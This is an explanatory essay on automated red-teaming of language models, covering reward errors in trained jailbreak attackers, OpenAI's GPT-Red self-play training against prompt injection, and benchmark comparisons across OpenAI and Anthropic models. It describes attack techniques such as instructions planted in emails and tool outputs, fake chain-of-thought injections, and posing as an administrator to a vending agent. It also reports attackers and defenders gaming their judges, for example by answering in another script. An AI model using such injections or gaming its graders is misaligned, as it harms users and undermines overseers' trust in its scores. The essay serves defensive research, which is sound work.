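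The jailbreak attackers of Beutel and colleagues had a related problem. Half of their success reward came from a general filter for unsafe text, and half from a check on the assigned goal. Satisfying both was hard, and the attackers mostly ignored the goal. With the novelty reward, 86% of attacks succeeded according to the filter, but only 3% according to the goal check. The answers may have been unsafe, but the 86% figure is a poor measure of how often the attackers achieved their assigned goals.

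*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of scoring error in tests of a financial chatbot's safeguards at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

- The attack may be invalid. In one task, the attacker has to get a given piece of personal information past a detector. If the attack leaves the information out, the detector correctly finds nothing, which looks like a win. A separate check that the information is present catches this, but a check that is too strict also throws out valid attacks.
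- The judge may credit the wrong failure. If the goal is to make the chatbot break one rule and it breaks another, the attacker should not get credit for the first. The judge therefore has to score the reply against the chosen goal.
- The equipment may fail. An empty reply or an unreadable score says nothing about the defender, so the system gives it no credit and leaves it out of training.

To find errors of the second kind, the researchers searched the written explanations of their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, for signs that it had counted an unrelated failure as a win for the attacker. One researcher reviewed 274 suspicious wins and found that the attacker had missed its goal in every case. Because the review covered only suspicious wins, it doesn't show how common such errors are.

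Their schedule makes these errors more serious because it starts with detailed goals and allows broader ones as the attacker collects wins. A false win therefore reinforces a useless attack and brings the next stage closer. Liu, Kemik and colleagues also warn that the system may generate the same misleading goal again.

A replacement judge may also make mistakes. After training on Opus's verdicts, a small model called Laya agreed with Opus 92% of the time, up from 53%, but it may have learned Opus's mistakes too. Another model, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false wins. On a wider set of examples, however, it recognised only two-thirds of the wins that Opus had credited, and without independent labels it is unclear how many of the wins it rejected were real. Rejecting real wins removes useful attacks from training. The researchers have not yet trained an attacker with any of the replacement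 judges.

Defenders can exploit a judge as well. In the Microsoft training, a defender could avoid a bad score by answering an English request in another script, so Bullwinkel and colleagues gave such answers no reward. Tava's result may also depend partly on the judge, since the classifier might have been more likely to label fictional answers as harmful. Nobody checked its labels by hand.

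## GPT-Red: self-play in the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to find prompt injections that work on other models, and had to deal with both attacker collapse and false wins during that training. It then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, a family of three models from July 2026: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to Wallace and colleagues, training GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

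### The Atlas attacker

OpenAI used an earlier version of the idea to protect Atlas, its web browser, which has an agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to plant instructions in the emails and web pages that this agent reads. Before committing to an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on the draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again.

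This record was more useful than a pass or fail result because some of the attacks had to steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one example, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The record also gave OpenAI's attacker an advantage over real attackers, who can't see the agent's private reasoning.

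OpenAI trained new versions of the agent on the attacks the attacker found, prioritizing those that the current agent failed to resist. By December 2025 it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. The post gives no success rates before and after retraining, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

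### What GPT-Red may change and see

GPT-Red attacks many kinds of agent instead of one product. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the developer, then the user, and text returned by tools last. In a direct prompt injection, a message from the user (or sometimes the developer) tries to override a higher-ranking instruction. An indirect injection is placed in text that a tool returns.

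In indirect attacks, GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool response, such as one search result or email, or a small set of unimportant files. It cannot change privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go. Attack goals include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

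GPT-Red can also query the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes receives a full record of the defender's actions, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because the attacker never sees the defender's weights, but few real attackers would learn this much. The threat model is also narrower than real life in one way, since a real attacker could plant instructions on several web pages at once.

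Most of the training scenarios are ordinary tasks from OpenAI's existing training data. The system pauses an agent at a tool call, lets the attacker edit the tool's output, and then resumes the agent. This method can cover web browsing, email, calendars and coding with little effort, and more scenarios become available as OpenAI trains its models on new kinds of work. In some scenarios, the attacker has an image generator and must hide its instruction in a picture, such as a scanned receipt.

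### Practising on the defender

GPT-Red works in a terminal, where it saves a draft attack as a file and submits it to the defender through a tool. The tool puts the draft in its assigned place, runs the defender and reports what happened, along with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit a few words of the file instead of rewriting the whole attack.

GPT-Red can also write programs that run many tests at once. In one example, the defender had to sort messages by the first car brand mentioned, and GPT-Red tried to make it pick the wrong brand. GPT-Red tested five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions fooled the defender every time and the fifth fooled it once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the four. In another case, it learned to uncover a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

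Training improved GPT-Red's use of the tool. It succeeded more often than an untrained GPT-5.5 attacker after the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

### One iteration of self-play

GPT-Red and a group of defenders train together. Each iteration has seven steps.

1. The system picks a task, the files that go with it and one of the defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, and gives the attacker whatever information the threat model allows.
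3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the practice runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Some of the checks in step 4 are ordinary code and others are language models. They may, for example, require the attack to stay below a certain length or to have the format of a real tool response. Without them, the attacker could earn rewards by changing things that no outsider controls.

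In most indirect scenarios, the two rewards are not exact opposites. The attacker wins if a valid attack achieves its goal, while the defender wins only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If the defender ignores the injected instruction but abandons the task, neither side wins. The defender therefore can't earn its reward by refusing to work whenever something looks suspicious, and the attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the defender. Paulus and colleagues objected to zero-sum rewards because they wanted to remove the same incentive.

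In direct injections, the attacker and defender often have opposite rewards. The defender has to keep a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a program checks whether it did. For jailbreaks, a judge measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, so the attacker gets partial credit for partial success. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation or similar change, because the answer would give the user no new information. They also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

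Some false wins still got through. In one scenario, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although a person might not have. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities. They inspected their validity checks and judged them highly effective, but give no error rate. For tests added in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports grading that is less ambiguous and harder to exploit.

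### How the difficulty rises

During a self-play run, the difficulty of the attacks depends on what the defenders have learned. When a defender learns to resist a strategy, that strategy stops earning rewards, and the attacker's success rate drops until it finds another. Wallace and colleagues saw these dips repeatedly in a large run. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early, and more elaborate attacks appeared later. One of these was "fake chain-of-thought", in which the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion.

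In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that it finished training the attacker before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in this process. Neither account describes training GPT-Red further while GPT-5.6 was learning, so GPT-5.6 probably faced an attacker of fixed skill. GPT-Red can still tailor an attack by testing drafts.

For OpenAI's production models, attacker difficulty rose mainly from one generation to the next. The company trained a series of attackers with increasing amounts of computation and used each in training the next production model. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5. When a production model is more capable and more robust, the next attacker has a better starting point and a harder opponent. OpenAI first used GPT-Red's precursors in training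 GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

OpenAI reports how often successive models resisted two fixed sets of known indirect injections:

| Attacks placed in | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search results and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not given | 91.0% |

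Increasingly strong attackers may explain the rise, but each new model also differed from the last in many other ways. Fixed attacks become less informative with each generation because developers have had longer to train against similar ones.

### Learning attackers and frozen attackers

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments with direct injections to test whether the attacker needs to learn. Each defender was a small GPT-5 model, and the attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests. One defender trained against a frozen attacker, another against a frozen attacker that could test its drafts, and a third against an attacker that learned by self-play. The third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

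The test probably favoured that defender. The score was an average over direct-injection benchmarks, apparently the six that Wallace and colleagues later used for GPT-5.6. Five of them consist of attacks from OpenAI's own attackers, many of them trained by self-play, and the defender had practised against a similar attacker. The experiment also did not test training a defender against an attacker that has already finished learning, which OpenAI seems to have done for GPT-5.6.

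A second comparison matched attackers from different points in training with defenders from different points. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was building up skills rather than cycling through the same strategies.

They also trained attackers against defenders that did not learn. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies. The paper gives no figures for this result, but it agrees with the Microsoft study, in which attackers collapsed while training against a frozen GPT-4.1.

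### One defender or many

A single defender, even one that was learning, often wasn't enough to prevent collapse, so Wallace and colleagues added more defenders, particularly ones that were strong against different kinds of attack.

To see why this helps, suppose one trick beats six of nine defenders. An attacker facing one of those six can collect the full reward by using the trick every time. If it faces all nine, the trick loses a third of its games, so it has a reason to identify which defender it is playing and learn something else for the other three. It can use the practice queries to probe a defender before choosing its approach.

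In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, Wallace and colleagues tested the attacks that had succeeded against each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each defender. This is reasonable evidence that a varied population discourages reliance on one universal attack. It is less clear how varied GPT-Red's attacks are in absolute terms, because the researchers judged variety by reading the attacks and report no diversity score like those used by Tava and by Beutel and colleagues.

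### GPT-Red as an attacker

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios when it attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the late-2025 competition on indirect injections, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Being able to test drafts explains part of the lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and considerably better when it could test drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

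GPT-Red also worked outside simulations. Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs, takes orders and sets prices for a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real agent by posing as an administrator. It got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, had the agent order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

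GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 attacker each had three runs on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

### Training on the weaker attacks

Wallace and colleagues ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender model and ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held out the stronger half for testing. For example, if four attacks succeeded 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, GPT-5.6 would train on the first two and face the last two only in the test.

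The split tests whether learning to resist weak attacks also protects against stronger ones. It can't show whether GPT-5.6 would resist a different attacker, because both halves come from GPT-Red and may use many of the same strategies. The test may also be easier than it appears, because an attack could rank high by exploiting a quirk of the model used for the ranking, and might fail against GPT-5.6 even if GPT-5.6 had no extra training.

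Two further sets of tests used situations kept out of training. One contained a collection of tasks from each domain, such as web search. The other covered the whole domain of coding agents.

During training, GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks rose above 50% on every held-out set and reached 89% on the best. The researchers measured the same model as it learned, which gives better evidence that the training worked than comparing two model generations would, though GPT-5.6 was learning many other tasks at the same time. On the set where it resisted least, nearly half of the attacks may still have succeeded. Wallace and colleagues note that ambiguous scenarios and grading errors sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%.

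### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

The researchers also let GPT-Red write new attacks on each recent model in the competition scenarios. Its success rate fell with each successive model, to under 4% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so Sol, the most capable of the three, was slightly easier to attack than the others. With direct injections, GPT-Red succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time.

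These rates are not comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because the 84% is a share of scenarios and the rates for GPT-5.6 are shares of individual attempts. An attacker that fails 19 times and then steals the data has a success rate of only 5% per attempt.

Small rates such as the 3.8% can add up quickly over repeated attempts, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model from Anthropic, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than average.

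GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people wrote for the 2025 competition, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. This is encouraging, but people wrote those attacks against older models, and the Gemini tests showed how much replaying old attacks can overstate robustness.

The largest improvement was on fake chain-of-thought attacks. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The attacks came from an attacker that had specialised in this strategy, so an older model's very low score is not surprising. GPT-5.1 had been trained to rank instructions by source but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker, and the two models differ in many other ways. The later GPT-Red also used fake chain-of-thought, so GPT-5.6's training probably included the strategy. The result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed a serious known weakness, but little evidence of how well GPT-5.6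 resists strategies that GPT-Red never found.

Finding the weakness before outsiders exploited it may still have been valuable. Another research group independently discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time.

### The missing fresh attacker

GPT-Red is a demanding test in some ways. It adapts to each defender, has more information than most outsiders could get, and attacks the model without the extra protections in OpenAI's products. But GPT-5.6 had been trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed. Wallace and colleagues report no test with a fresh attacker, the kind that defeated the hardened KataGo networks.

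GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images than on written prompt injections. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5 on its test of multi-turn jailbreaks. If GPT-5.6 had become more robust only because it was a better model, its resistance to jailbreaks should probably have improved too. This suggests that the targeted training caused much of the gain on prompt injections, and that the gain did not extend much to other kinds of attack.

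The announcement also says that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests. It gives no figures for either claim, so the training's side effects are hard to judge.

### Outside tests

The closest thing to an independent test is a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's own system card. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed within 15 attempts.

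| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |

In Anthropic's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5, whereas OpenAI's own tests showed a clear improvement. This is the most important evidence against a broad gain in robustness. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and helped to build the benchmark, so some caution is reasonable. But OpenAI later reported an even higher attack success rate for Sol, 27.0%, on a different Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, so the evidence of Sol's weakness does not come from Anthropic alone.

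Several things could explain the difference between OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's attacks originated with people, who may use strategies that GPT-Red doesn't. Gray Swan's benchmark also includes agents that operate a computer through its screen, and GPT-Red had relatively little training with images. The attacks in OpenAI's later set came from competitions held in early 2026, after the one whose attacks GPT-5.6 resisted completely, so a model can evidently resist older human attacks and still be vulnerable to newer ones.

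### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the method with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct ones. On the 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, with Astra's safeguards switched on.

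On OpenAI's own test of indirect injections, failures fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks, they fell by a factor of about three. The two factors aren't directly comparable because the measures differ, but if the model had partly overfitted to OpenAI's attacker, we would expect a larger gain on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had introduced the internal tests for GPT-5.6 and had kept training its models on this kind of attack in the meantime. Still, a threefold improvement on attacks written by people is substantial, and much larger than the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on Anthropic's benchmark. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

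OpenAI also made its jailbreak tests harder. In one, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In another, the attackers adapted over several turns, had not been used in training, and were quite different from those that had. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. These held-out attackers are a better check for overfitting than GPT-Red's stronger half, though OpenAI does not say that it trained any of them against the finished Astra.

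### Other laboratories

In the accounts discussed here, OpenAI describes its training against prompt injection in more detail than its competitors describe theirs. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card as an example of the common method of rewarding a model for resisting attacks from people, prompted language models or real use. Google's 2025 study of Gemini described similar training on automated attacks.

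Anthropic also relies on protections around the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company improved the classifiers and intervention mechanisms for its browser extension, employs expert human attackers and enters public competitions. An adaptive attacker that combined known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, and the article describes this as a meaningful risk. Microsoft uses a similar mix of defenses, including "spotlighting", which separates untrusted text from the user's instructions.

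By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting even better results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a fair sample of real ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Claude's better scores on the Gray Swan benchmark do not show that Anthropic's training methods are better than OpenAI's, because the models differ in too many other respects and no published test has compared the two companies' methods on the same model.
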